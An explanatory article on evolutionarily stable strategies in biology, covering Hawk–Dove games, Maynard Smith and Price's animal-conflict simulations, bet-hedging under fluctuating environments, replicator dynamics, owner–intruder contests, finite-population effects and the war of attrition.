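# Evolutionarily stable strategies and mixed populations: when one type is best and when diversity wins

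## Strategies, fitness and two kinds of mixture

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once almost everyone in the population uses it. To invade means to increase from a very small share. The idea belongs to evolutionary game theory, which treats encounters between organisms as games and reproductive success as the score. The British biologist John Maynard Smith and the American George Price popularized it with a 1973 paper on animal fights. The paper offered an explanation of why rivals of the same species often threaten and display instead of fighting to the death, without assuming that animals hold back for the good of the species.

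Whether selection ends in one best type depends on what counts as a strategy, what the payoff measures, and whether that payoff depends on other animals or on conditions such as the weather. Readers can easily assume that it always does, because the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy starts from a population in which everybody uses the same strategy.

### Strategies and payoffs

Maynard Smith (1982), in *The basic model*, defines a strategy as a specification of what an individual will do in any situation it may meet. He adds that the word "phenotype", meaning an organism's observable traits, would serve just as well. A plant's growth form can be a strategy, and so can the age at which an animal first breeds or the ratio of sons to daughters among its young. None of this requires thought. According to *Game Theory in the Ecological Context* (Riechert and Hammerstein, 1983), individual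 plants and animals merely perform an inherited programme, and selection shapes that programme over many generations.

An individual with a pure strategy always does the same thing. An individual with a mixed strategy chooses among several actions with fixed probabilities, for example fighting in half of all contests and retreating in the other half.

A strategy's score is its payoff, which in classical game theory measures whatever the player values. Riechert and Hammerstein instead define it as the change in expected Darwinian fitness that results from playing the strategy. Fitness has many definitions. The basic one, according to Smith, Doulcier and colleagues in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, is the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. The number is an expected one because a well-equipped animal can die young through bad luck.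 Many philosophers therefore treat fitness as a propensity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. An organism can be fit and leave no young, just as a glass can be fragile and never break.

Luck also affects whether a mutant can invade. Smith and colleagues cite a 1927 result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that, in a population of constant size, a new mutant with a small advantage s escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2s. A mutant that leaves 1% more offspring than the rest still dies out about 98 times in 100. The usual definition of an ESS leaves out this element of chance. It assumes a very large population and depends only on whether a rare type does better or worse than the common one.

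E(p,q) is the expected payoff to an individual that uses strategy p against an opponent that uses strategy q. The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent backs off, and a Dove retreats as soon as its opponent escalates. If the resource is worth 2 units of fitness and an injury reduces fitness by 4, two Doves share the resource and get 1 each. Two Hawks fight, each equally likely to win or to be hurt, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average.

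| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

E(Hawk, Dove) = 2 and E(Dove, Hawk) = 0. A mixed strategy's payoff is the average of the payoffs of the strategies it mixes, weighted by how often it plays each. An animal that plays Hawk half the time and Dove the other half gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 against a Dove.

Modellers turn payoffs into offspring by adding them to a baseline, the fitness an animal would have without any contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) then calculates a type's share of the next generation as its current share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. With a baseline of 5 and a population of 10% Hawks, a Hawk has fitness 5 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 6.7, a Dove has 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, and the average is 5.98. Hawks therefore make up 0.1 × 6.7/5.98,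 or about 11.2%, of the next generation.

### Playing against others and playing against the weather

In that table, Hawk does better against a Dove and Dove does better against a Hawk, so the success of each type depends on how common each is. Biologists call this frequency dependence. The problem is much easier without it. Riechert and Hammerstein point out that ordinary optimisation, which means working out the best design and expecting selection to approach it, suits cases in which an individual's performance neither affects nor depends on that of others.

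*Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) models tadpoles in temporary ponds, an example of that easier sort. A tadpole that waits longer before turning into a frog becomes a bigger and more fertile frog, but it dies if the pond dries up first. The payoff table has one column for wet years and one for dry years, and its entries stay the same however many other tadpoles wait or hurry. This is a game against nature, meaning that a tadpole's strategy is matched with environmental conditions instead of competitors' strategies.

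In 1961 the geneticist Richard Lewontin applied game theory to evolution by treating whole populations as players against nature, with the survival of the species as the payoff, that hedge against the worst case. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) argues that this approach left out competition within the population and the dependence of success on frequency. William Hamilton included both in his 1967 work on sex ratios. Price then wrote a long manuscript on retaliation in animal fights, and Maynard Smith, after seeing it when it was submitted to *Nature*, worked out a formal definition of the ESS. The ESS thus came from games among members of a population, while the results on hedging came mostly from games against nature.

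Many organisms' success depends on both the weather and competition. Smith and colleagues model an annual plant whose seeds either germinate this year or wait in the soil. In a drought year, seeds that germinate leave no offspring. In a good year, each seedling produces less as the ground fills with other seedlings. We can still look for a germination probability that no other can invade, so the ESS concept applies beyond fights. But measuring the plant's success over many years requires a particular kind of average.

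### Two averages

Suppose wet and dry years alternate, and a population doubles in each wet year and falls to 0.4 of its size in each dry year. Starting from 1,000 individuals, it goes to 2,000, then 800, then 1,600, then 640. Each pair of years multiplies the population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so about 107 individuals remain after twenty years. The constant yearly factor with the same effect is the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. Their arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, which misleadingly looks like growth of 20% a year.

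For n years with growth factors w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the geometric mean is

G = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n), or equivalently ln G = (ln w₁ + ln w₂ + … + ln wₙ)/n.

A doubling adds 0.69 to the sum of logarithms and a fall to 0.4 subtracts 0.92, so the bad year outweighs the good one. A single year with a factor of zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other years were. In the model of the annual plant, a genotype whose seeds all germinate at once therefore disappears in the first drought.

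Two types can even have the same arithmetic mean and very different fates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon: one organism has 2 offspring every year, another has 1 and 3 in alternate years. Both average 2. After ten generations the steady line numbers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the fluctuating one 3⁵ = 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.)

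If the fluctuating type's number of offspring varies by location instead of by year, the same does not hold for a large population whose young scatter at random over the locations, contrary to the encyclopedia. Every year half the individuals land in poor places and leave 1 offspring, and half land in good places and leave 3, so the type as a whole doubles as reliably as its rival. According to Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, variation that affects all individuals in a generation at once, such as a drought, calls for the geometric mean over generations, while variation from one individual to the next calls for the arithmetic mean within each generation.

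No real population grows by a constant factor forever, because crowding eventually stops it. But if crowding affects every type equally, it does not change their relative shares, so the type with the higher long-run growth factor still gains on the others. The theory of hedging deals with how far selection favours the highest geometric mean.

### Two ways to be diverse

If half the tadpoles in a pond develop fast and half slowly, there may be two genotypes, one for each speed, or a single genotype whose carriers each produce fast and slow young in equal numbers. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, describe this as the contrast between a complex population of simple individuals and a simple population of complex ones. Counting the fast and slow tadpoles would not show which kind of population it is, but rearing the young of a single parent would, at least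 if the parent reproduces asexually.

"Homogeneous" is an ambiguous description of the second pond, because its members share one genotype but look as varied as those in the first. It is safer to call a population uniform when all its members carry the same genotype, whether or not they look or act alike, and genetically mixed when it contains several genotypes, each with its own strategy. A genotype whose offspring take several forms in fixed proportions is a hedging genotype, which the technical literature calls a case of diversified bet-hedging. A population made up entirely of one hedging genotype is therefore uniform, even though its members are diverse in form.

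In a game like Hawk–Dove, the difference hardly affects the payoffs. With the numbers above, an animal that meets a random opponent faces a Hawk half the time, whether the population is half Hawks and half Doves or every member tosses a coin before each contest. Either way, playing Hawk and playing Dove each yield 0.5 on average. Some theoretical frameworks therefore treat the two populations as the same. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith compared them in a series of models, from a simple one with fluctuating selection to a Hawk–Dove game in a finite population, and concluded that selection does discriminate between them, in subtle ways that expose limits of the ESS framework.

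The difference can be large when fitness depends on the weather. Suppose form A multiplies by 2 in a wet year and by 0.4 in a dry one, and form B does the reverse. Wet and dry years alternate, starting with a wet one, and a population of 1,000 starts out half A and half B.

| Population | After the wet year | After the dry year | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two genotypes, one per form | 1,000 A + 200 B = 1,200 | 400 A + 400 B = 800 | 328 |
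| One hedging genotype | 1,200 | 1,440 | 6,192 |

After the first year both populations number 1,200. The genetically mixed one enters the dry year with five-sixths of its individuals of form A. In the other, survivors of either form produce young of both forms in equal numbers, so that population enters the dry year with equal proportions and again grows by a factor of 1.2. Either form alone would decline, with a geometric mean growth factor of 0.89 a year, but the two together grow when their proportions are restored every generation. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that when populations are genetic mixtures, comparing their average success is not enough, because selection within a population changes the mixture.

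The numbers in this example favor the hedging genotype. If every year were wet, a pure A genotype would double annually and greatly outnumber it.

### Four views and two questions

Biologists have drawn four different conclusions about whether one type or a mixture does best. The first is that selection settles on a single type, the strategy that resists every rare rival. The second is that several types can instead persist together because each gains when it is rare. The third comes from the theory of unpredictable environments, which points to a single hedging genotype that produces several visible forms. The fourth, which concerns groups more than lineages, is that a mixed population or community withstands shocks that a uniform one does not.

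Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing two questions. The first is which strategy, once common, cannot be displaced by any rare one. The second is which composition does best over the whole range of conditions that may arise. The answer to the second may be a robust mixed composition, which is a mixture of types or forms that does better than any single one.

A strategy can be evolutionarily stable without being best for the population, as a game in Sandholm (2007), *Evolutionary Game Theory*, shows. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection is an ESS because it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, yet a population of cooperators would get twice the payoff of the defectors that replace it. Changing weather can create a similar mismatch. The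 hedging genotype in the example above grows every year, wet or dry, but in wet years it grows more slowly than a genotype that produces only form A.

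## The view that selection settles on one type

The case for a single winner is simplest when a type's success does not depend on what the others do. Suppose one genotype of an asexual plant leaves 5% more offspring than its rival in every generation, however common it is. The ratio of its numbers to its rival's then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, the better type must raise this ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase that takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 190 generations. Starting from 1%, it reaches 10% after about 49 generations and half after about 94.

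In this calculation, the better type keeps spreading past 99% and its rival's share falls towards zero. The main uncertainty comes at the start, when the better type is still rare. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) uses a model in which one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. In this model, a single mutant with relative fitness r takes over a population of N individuals with probability (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). For r = 1.05 and a large population, that is about 4.8%. Haldane's formula gives about 10%, because his model has less variation in family size.

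Contests between animals are harder to analyse, because what pays depends on what the opponent does.

### Limited fighting

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why males of some species fight in ways that limit injury, when winners gain mates and territory and selection might be expected to favour the most damaging weapons and tactics. The males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many animals and endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that this relies on selection between groups, which they thought effective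 only in rather special circumstances, and they looked instead for an advantage to the individual.

They simulated contests on a computer as a series of alternating moves. At each move an animal could use a conventional tactic (wrestling, for a snake), use a dangerous one (fangs), or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then always retreated. Winning was worth 60 points, a serious injury cost 100 and a scratch cost 2. An uninjured animal also earned up to 20 points for saving time. They programmed five strategies:

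- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats at once from an opponent that does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics.
- Bully starts with dangerous tactics but backs down if the opponent fights back twice.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless the opponent turns dangerous, and then responds in kind.
- Prober-Retaliator is like Retaliator, except that 5% of the time it tries a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent does not hit back.

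Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy at the top against the opponent on the left.

| Opponent | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
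| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

A strategy's row shows whether it can resist invaders, because a rare mutant meets almost nobody but the common type. Among Hawks, a Hawk loses 19.5 points per contest while a Mouse gains 19.5, so Mice would spread. Among Retaliators, a Hawk loses 18.1 and a Retaliator gains 29.0, and no other strategy does better than a Retaliator. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that restraint benefits the individual because retaliation against an all-out attack harms the attacker, and because an animal that retreats unhurt can compete for a mate later.

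The result depends on the assumed probabilities and payoffs, as they acknowledged. If a single dangerous move injured the opponent 90% of the time, striking first would be the better strategy and Hawk would be stable. The same would be true if retreating unhurt were as bad as a serious injury, as it might be in a species whose males fight only once in their lives.

### The two conditions

The formal definition appears later in the same paper. Let I be the strategy that almost everyone uses and J any alternative. I is an ESS if, for every J, either

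E(I,I) > E(J,I),

or E(I,I) = E(J,I) and E(I,J) > E(J,J).

Both parts follow from a comparison of average payoffs. If a share ε of the population uses J and animals meet at random, residents earn more than mutants by

(1 − ε) × [E(I,I) − E(J,I)] + ε × [E(I,J) − E(J,J)].

When ε is tiny, the first bracket determines the sign unless it is exactly zero. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use the term "equilibrium condition" for the requirement that no J does better against I than I does against itself. This condition rules out invasion by mutants that have an immediate advantage against the common type, as Mice do among Hawks.

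The stability condition applies when the first bracket is zero, meaning a mutant does as well as the residents in nearly all its encounters. Selection does not remove such a mutant, and Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that its numbers can drift upwards by chance until mutants often meet each other. The residents are safe only if they do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

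Retaliator, their leading example, does not meet this standard. Mice and Retaliators both earn 29.0 against a Retaliator, and both earn 29.0 against a Mouse, because neither type ever starts a dangerous fight. Retaliator therefore meets only a weaker standard, which Sandholm calls neutral stability and which allows ties in both comparisons. Because of these ties, Mice can increase by drift. If they exceed about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators earn more than Retaliators and replace them as the main type.

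Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, report that Gale and Eaves had found a second stable outcome for the same strategies, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. With the payoffs in the table, the mixture is stable at about 58% Hawks. Both types then earn about 20.4, slightly more than the 19.5 a Mouse would get. Which outcome evolves depends on how the ancestral population behaved. Maynard Smith and Parker also note that a strategy can be shown to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives. Any claim that selection has found the best type is therefore relative to that set.

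### Three games with a uniform outcome

In the Hawk–Dove game, suppose the prize adds V = 4 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts C = 2. Two Hawks get (4 − 2)/2 = 1 each, two Doves get 2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. Hawk does better than Dove against both Hawks (1 versus 0) and Doves (4 versus 2), so it is a pure ESS and Dove cannot persist. If C is greater than V, neither pure strategy is stable.

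With a baseline fitness of 5, Hawks go from 1% to 99% of the population in a little over 40 generations. Average fitness falls from about 7 to about 6 over that time because Hawks increasingly fight one another. The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, with Dove in place of cooperation. In the version of that game given earlier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator against either kind of opponent. Defection therefore spreads like a type with a constant advantage, at least when the players meet only once.

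Sandholm's stag hunt has two pure ESSs. A hunter who goes after hare always catches one, worth 1 in this example. Hunting stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters gets nothing, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters gets 1 instead of 4, so neither strategy can invade the other. If x is the share of stag hunters, hunting stag earns 4x on average and hunting hare earns 1, so stag hunting takes over if its starting share is above a quarter and disappears if it is below.

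Mutants must exceed a certain share of the population to spread, and Hofbauer and Sigmund call this share the invasion barrier. It is 25% for stag hunters entering a population of hare hunters, and 75% for hare hunters entering a population of stag hunters.

Warning colours seem to work in a similar way, since predators learn to avoid the pattern they meet most often. *Balanced polymorphisms and their divergence in a Heliconius butterfly* reports that earlier experiments with live *Heliconius* butterflies found attack rates of 36–37% on exotic patterns and 0% on the local one. With artificial models the gap was much smaller, at 5–11.5% for exotic patterns and 4–6.5% for the local one. Such predators would favour whichever pattern became common in a place first. That pressure does not always produce uniformity, though, since the butterfly in that study maintains more than one form.

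### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions compare payoffs at one moment. To follow the shares of the types over time, modellers use the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. If type i has share xᵢ and average payoff fᵢ, and the population's average payoff is f̄, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A type's share of the population grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With only two types, the share x of one type changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between its payoff and the other type's.

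| Game | x is the share of | dx/dt | Final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant advantage s | the better type | s x(1 − x) | all of the better type |
| Hawk–Dove, V = 4, C = 2 | Hawks | x(1 − x)(2 − x) | all Hawks |
| Prisoner's dilemma | defectors | x(1 − x) | all defectors |
| Stag hunt | stag hunters | x(1 − x)(4x − 1) | all stag if x starts above ¼, all hare if below |

Under this equation, apart from the trivial case in which both types always do equally well, either one type always wins, the winner depends on the starting proportions, or the two types coexist. The first two outcomes leave only one type in the population.

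Hofbauer and Sigmund set out what mathematicians have proved about the equation in general. In a game whose players all choose from the same strategies, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is a best reply to itself. It is strict if every other strategy does worse against it, so a strict Nash equilibrium is always an ESS. It is also always pure, because a mix of fighting and retreating can be a best reply to itself only if both do equally well against it, and then always fighting would be just as good a reply.

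Every ESS, pure or mixed, is a stable rest point of the replicator equation, meaning that a population slightly displaced from it moves back. Some games with three or more strategies also have stable rest points that are not ESSs. Other games have no ESS. One example is rock-paper-scissors when a loss lowers fitness more than a win raises it, in which case the shares of the three types swing more and more widely.

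The replicator equation treats change as continuous, but annual plants and many insects have separate generations. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in their handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory*, show that a mixed ESS can become unstable when the model proceeds generation by generation. Strict Nash equilibria remain stable in many such models, so the theory is more reliable for pure outcomes than for mixed ones.

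### Owners and intruders

So far the two contestants have been interchangeable, but in most real contests one animal is bigger or hungrier, or got there first. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed contests between an owner and an intruder in which each animal knows its role. A strategy must then state what to do in each role, for example "escalate as owner, retreat as intruder".

Take the Hawk–Dove game from the previous section, with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, and suppose each animal is the owner in half its contests. If everyone follows the rule "escalate as owner, retreat as intruder", a rare individual can expect the following payoffs.

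| Rare individual's strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The common rule | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Hawk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Always Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Retreat as owner, escalate as intruder | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The common rule is a strict Nash equilibrium, and so a pure ESS, in a game that has no pure ESS without roles. It works because it prevents fights, and it gives animals an average payoff of 1 per contest, twice what they get when half of them play Hawk at random. The role need not affect the value of the prize or the chance of winning.

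*A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, first published 1980) proves a much more general result, that every ESS is pure if two opponents always have different roles. This holds even if the animals have incomplete information about each other's role.

The proof in the lecture notes of Geritz (2011) shows that an ESS in such a game must be a strict Nash equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that residents toss a coin between escalating and retreating in both roles, which gives the two actions equal payoffs. A mutant that always escalates as owner but otherwise behaves like a resident gets the same payoff against residents as they do. In a contest without roles, such aggressive mutants would do badly against each other, which would keep them rare. Here, when two mutants meet, one is the intruder and behaves just like a resident, so the two never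 both use their extra aggression. The mutant therefore does as well against its own kind as a resident would, so the stability condition fails and the mutant can become more common by drift. Once owners escalate more than half the time, intruders do better to retreat, and the population moves towards the pure rule.

Selten's theorem does not determine which pure rule wins. "Retreat as owner, escalate as intruder" is also an ESS, by the same arithmetic with the roles swapped. According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, this reverse rule is almost nonexistent in nature, and the symmetric game cannot explain why. Maynard Smith and Parker offered a reason that applies to contests won by the more persistent animal. If the owner has more to lose than the intruder, a population that started out ignoring roles would evolve to let the owner win. The reverse rule would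 still be stable if it became established.

Field evidence for settling contests by ownership alone is mixed. Males of the speckled wood butterfly perch in pools of sunlight on the forest floor and chase rivals away. *Game theory in biology* describes an experiment in which a researcher netted the owner of a sunspot, waited for another male to settle there and then released the first one. The new owner always won the brief contest that followed. But in later field observations, when an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the old owner typically won the place back.

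One reason may be that ownership is worth fighting for. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that males holding a sunspot got about twice as many matings as males without one. According to Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, the rule is also stable only if an owner would put up a damaging enough fight, although such fights don't normally happen in a population that obeys the rule.

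Where the rule does hold, a pure ESS does not make everyone act alike. In any set of contests, an observer would see half the animals escalate and half retreat, as in a mixture of Hawks and Doves. The observer could tell the two cases apart only by following the same animal from one role to the other.

### Conditions for a uniform outcome

The results for pure ESSs rest on four assumptions about the population.

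- The payoffs stay fixed. The entries in the table are the same in every generation, so a strategy that is best this year is still best the next.
- Mutants are rare. In the stag hunt, a migrating group that made up 30% of the combined population could overturn an ESS that no single mutant could touch.
- Pairing is random. Suppose a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma meets another cooperator with probability r, even when cooperators are rare. It then earns 2r on average while a defector among defectors earns 1, so cooperators can invade if r is above one half.
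- The population is very large, so that chance plays no part.

The conditions guarantee genetic stability when offspring copy a parent's strategy, but Maynard Smith and Parker say there is no general rule for sexual reproduction with genetic recombination.

In a small population, either type can take over by chance. In the model Taylor and colleagues use, the process stops only when one type has replaced the other, so without new mutations the population always ends up uniform. A small population therefore does not favour diversity, but the type that takes over may differ from the one the ordinary theory predicts.

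Their first example has two strategies. A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A does better against either opponent, so it always wins in an infinite population. In a population of 21 or fewer, however, selection favours B. This is easiest to see with just two individuals, one of each type, who can meet only each other, so A earns 1.02 and B earns 3. A has the advantage at every frequency only in populations of 102 or more.

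Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, redefined the ESS for a population of N individuals. They compared each mutant with a neutral one, which has the same fitness as the residents and takes over with probability 1/N. Resident strategy B is stable in their sense if a single A mutant has lower fitness than the residents and its chance of taking over is below 1/N. Let a and b be A's payoffs against A and B, and let c and d be B's payoffs against A and B. If the contests make only a small difference to fitness, the chance of takeover is below 1/N when

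a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For large N this becomes a + 2b < c + 2d, so B must earn more than A in a population that is one-third A. The ordinary definition covers only the case where A is extremely rare.

In the stag hunt above, stag hunters do better than hare hunters once they exceed a quarter of the population, which is less than a third. With these payoffs, the inequality shows that hare hunting is stable in this sense only if N is below 5. In any population of six or more, selection favours a single stag hunter's descendants replacing the hare hunters, even though hare hunting is an ordinary ESS. The effect can be slight. If N is 20 and the contest accounts for 1% of fitness, the stag hunter's descendants take over about 5.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a neutral mutant. Nowak and colleagues mainly had in mind the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a single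 cooperator that returns favours can take over from defectors.

The ordinary ESS is still useful for large populations. Nowak and colleagues also show that, for a fixed strength of selection, the chance that a single mutant displaces a strict Nash equilibrium goes to zero as the population grows. In another example from Taylor and colleagues, A overtakes B in an infinite population only if its share exceeds 2/9. Selection favours a single A mutant replacing B in populations of 10 to 76 and opposes it in larger ones.

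### Stability and the good of the group

In some games, selection does raise the average payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that when the two players always receive equal payoffs, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the population's average payoff. Even then, the ESS may not give the highest average possible. Most contests are not like this, and selection can lower the average. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 2, a population of Doves earns an average of 2 per contest, while the Hawks that displace them earn 1.

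Experimenters have measured such a decline in phage φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Viruses that infect the same cell share the proteins each of them makes, so a virus can gain by making less and taking more. *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* describes how viruses that had evolved at a high ratio of viruses to cells outcompeted their ancestors in shared cells, but the population's fitness declined once they had taken over.

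The payoffs fit the prisoner's dilemma. If the ancestor's fitness among its own kind is set to 1, the evolved virus had a fitness of 1.99 when it was rare among ancestors and 0.83 among its own kind. The ancestor's fitness among evolved viruses was 0.65, which the experimenters inferred from the other measurements. Selection thus lowered the population's fitness from 1 to 0.83. Viruses kept at a low ratio to host cells, which reproduced mainly alongside their own clones, did not decline in this way.

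## The view that selection keeps a mixture because rare types gain

In the Hawk–Dove game, neither pure strategy is stable when the cost of injury exceeds the value of the prize. With a prize of V = 2 and an injury cost of C = 4, a lone Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks lose 1 each. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so selection keeps both.

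### A stable mixture of Hawks and Doves

Let q be the share of Hawks among the opponents an animal meets. A Hawk earns q(V − C)/2 + (1 − q)V on average and a Dove earns (1 − q)V/2. The Hawk's average payoff minus the Dove's is (V − Cq)/2, which is positive when q is below V/C and negative when q is above it. With V = 2 and C = 4, the two types earn the same when q is one half.

| Share of Hawks | Hawk earns | Dove earns | Population average |
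| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.62 |

With a baseline fitness of 5, Hawks that start at 1% of the population reach 45% after about 46 generations, then approach 50% more and more slowly.

The same balance point is an ESS in the formal sense. Suppose residents play Hawk with probability p = V/C. Every strategy earns the same against them, so the equilibrium condition is always a tie and everything depends on the stability condition. Take a mutant that plays Hawk with some other probability q. Against this mutant, residents and mutants differ only in how often they play Hawk, so

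E(p,q) − E(q,q) = (p − q)(V − Cq)/2 = (C/2)(p − q)²,

where the last step uses V = Cp. A square is never negative, and this one is zero only if the mutant plays exactly as the residents do. Maynard Smith and Parker reached the same result in their 1976 paper.

Selection against rare mutants in the mixture is weak. For a mutant that always plays Hawk, the expression above equals 0.5, but it matters only when mutants meet each other. If mutants make up 1% of the population, residents gain 0.005 more per contest than they do, or about 0.1% of their fitness. By contrast, in the game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 2, a rare Dove among Hawks gains 1 point less per contest than the Hawks do.

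Animals in the stable mixture earn an average of 0.5 each, while those in a population of only Doves would earn 1. The loss comes entirely from the quarter of contests in which two Hawks meet. An all-Dove population isn't stable, because a Hawk that appears in it earns 2. More dangerous weapons raise the average payoff at the balance point, which is (V/2)(1 − V/C). If an injury lowered an animal's payoff by 20 instead of 4, only a tenth of the animals would play Hawk and the average would rise to 0.9.

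All this assumes that opponents cannot tell their roles apart. When opponents always differ in role, as owner and intruder do, Selten's theorem rules out a mixed ESS.

### The Bishop–Cannings theorem

Tim Bishop and Chris Cannings published a theorem in 1978 showing that, in any mixed ESS, all the pure strategies earn the same payoff against the mixture and none of them can be an ESS alone.

The mixture's payoff is the weighted average of what its component strategies earn. If one component earned more than that average, a mutant that always played it would do better than the residents and invade. No component can earn less than the average unless another earns more, so all must earn the same.

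For the other half of the theorem, call the mixture I and one of its components J. Since I and J earn the same against I, I can resist J only if E(I,J) is greater than E(J,J). The same inequality means that a rare I does better than the Js in a population of Js, so J cannot be an ESS. The University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2013), a set of course solutions, uses this argument to exclude any ESS made from only some of the mixture's components.

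Equal payoffs are not enough to make a mixture stable. In the stag hunt from the previous section, both kinds of hunter earn 1 when a quarter of the population hunts stag. But each pure strategy is an ESS in that game, so by the theorem this mixture is not. A field biologist who finds two forms of an animal with equal success would therefore also need evidence that each form does better as it becomes rarer to conclude that the mixture is an ESS.

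### Waiting contests

Some mixtures contain a continuous range of strategies. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed display-only contests in which the animal that persists longer wins. Biologists call this model the war of attrition. Time spent displaying lowers both animals' fitness, and the contest ends when one gives up, so both lose as much fitness as the loser was willing to lose.

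No fixed waiting time can be stable. If everyone waits until the cost reaches m, each wins half the time and gets V/2 − m on average. A mutant that waits a moment longer wins every contest and gets V − m. Waiting times would therefore increase until m exceeded V/2. The average payoff would then be negative, and a mutant that gave up at once would do better, with a payoff of 0.

The stable solution is a random waiting time with a constant rate of quitting. Consider an animal deciding whether to hold on a little longer, at an extra cost of δ. If its opponent's chance of quitting in that interval is δ/V, the expected gain is V × δ/V = δ, which exactly covers the cost. The animal then does equally well whether it stays or leaves, at every moment. A constant quitting rate produces an exponential distribution of persistence:

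p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V).

Half the animals would give up before the cost reaches 0.69V, 37% would go on past V, and 5% would go on past 3V. To check stability, Maynard Smith compared this strategy with a mutant that always persists to a cost m. The mixed strategy's payoff against the mutant exceeds the mutant's payoff against itself by 2V e^(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m. This difference is smallest at m = 0.69V, where it is about 0.19V, so no mutant with a fixed waiting time can invade.

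On average the contestants gain nothing, because each wins half the time, which is worth V/2, and the average cost to each is also V/2. Maynard Smith noted that V measures the difference between winning and losing, for example between breeding in a good territory and breeding in a poorer one, so a payoff of zero does not mean that the animals starve. He added that a group would do best if its members waited only a very short random time. According to Nalebuff and Riley (1985), the average payoff is no longer zero when contestants value the prize differently and each knows only its own valuation.

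Maynard Smith also predicted that an animal should display with constant intensity and give no sign of when it will quit. He cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied greatly in length and the eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end. The variation in length is weak support for an exponential distribution in particular, since many other explanations would also predict it.

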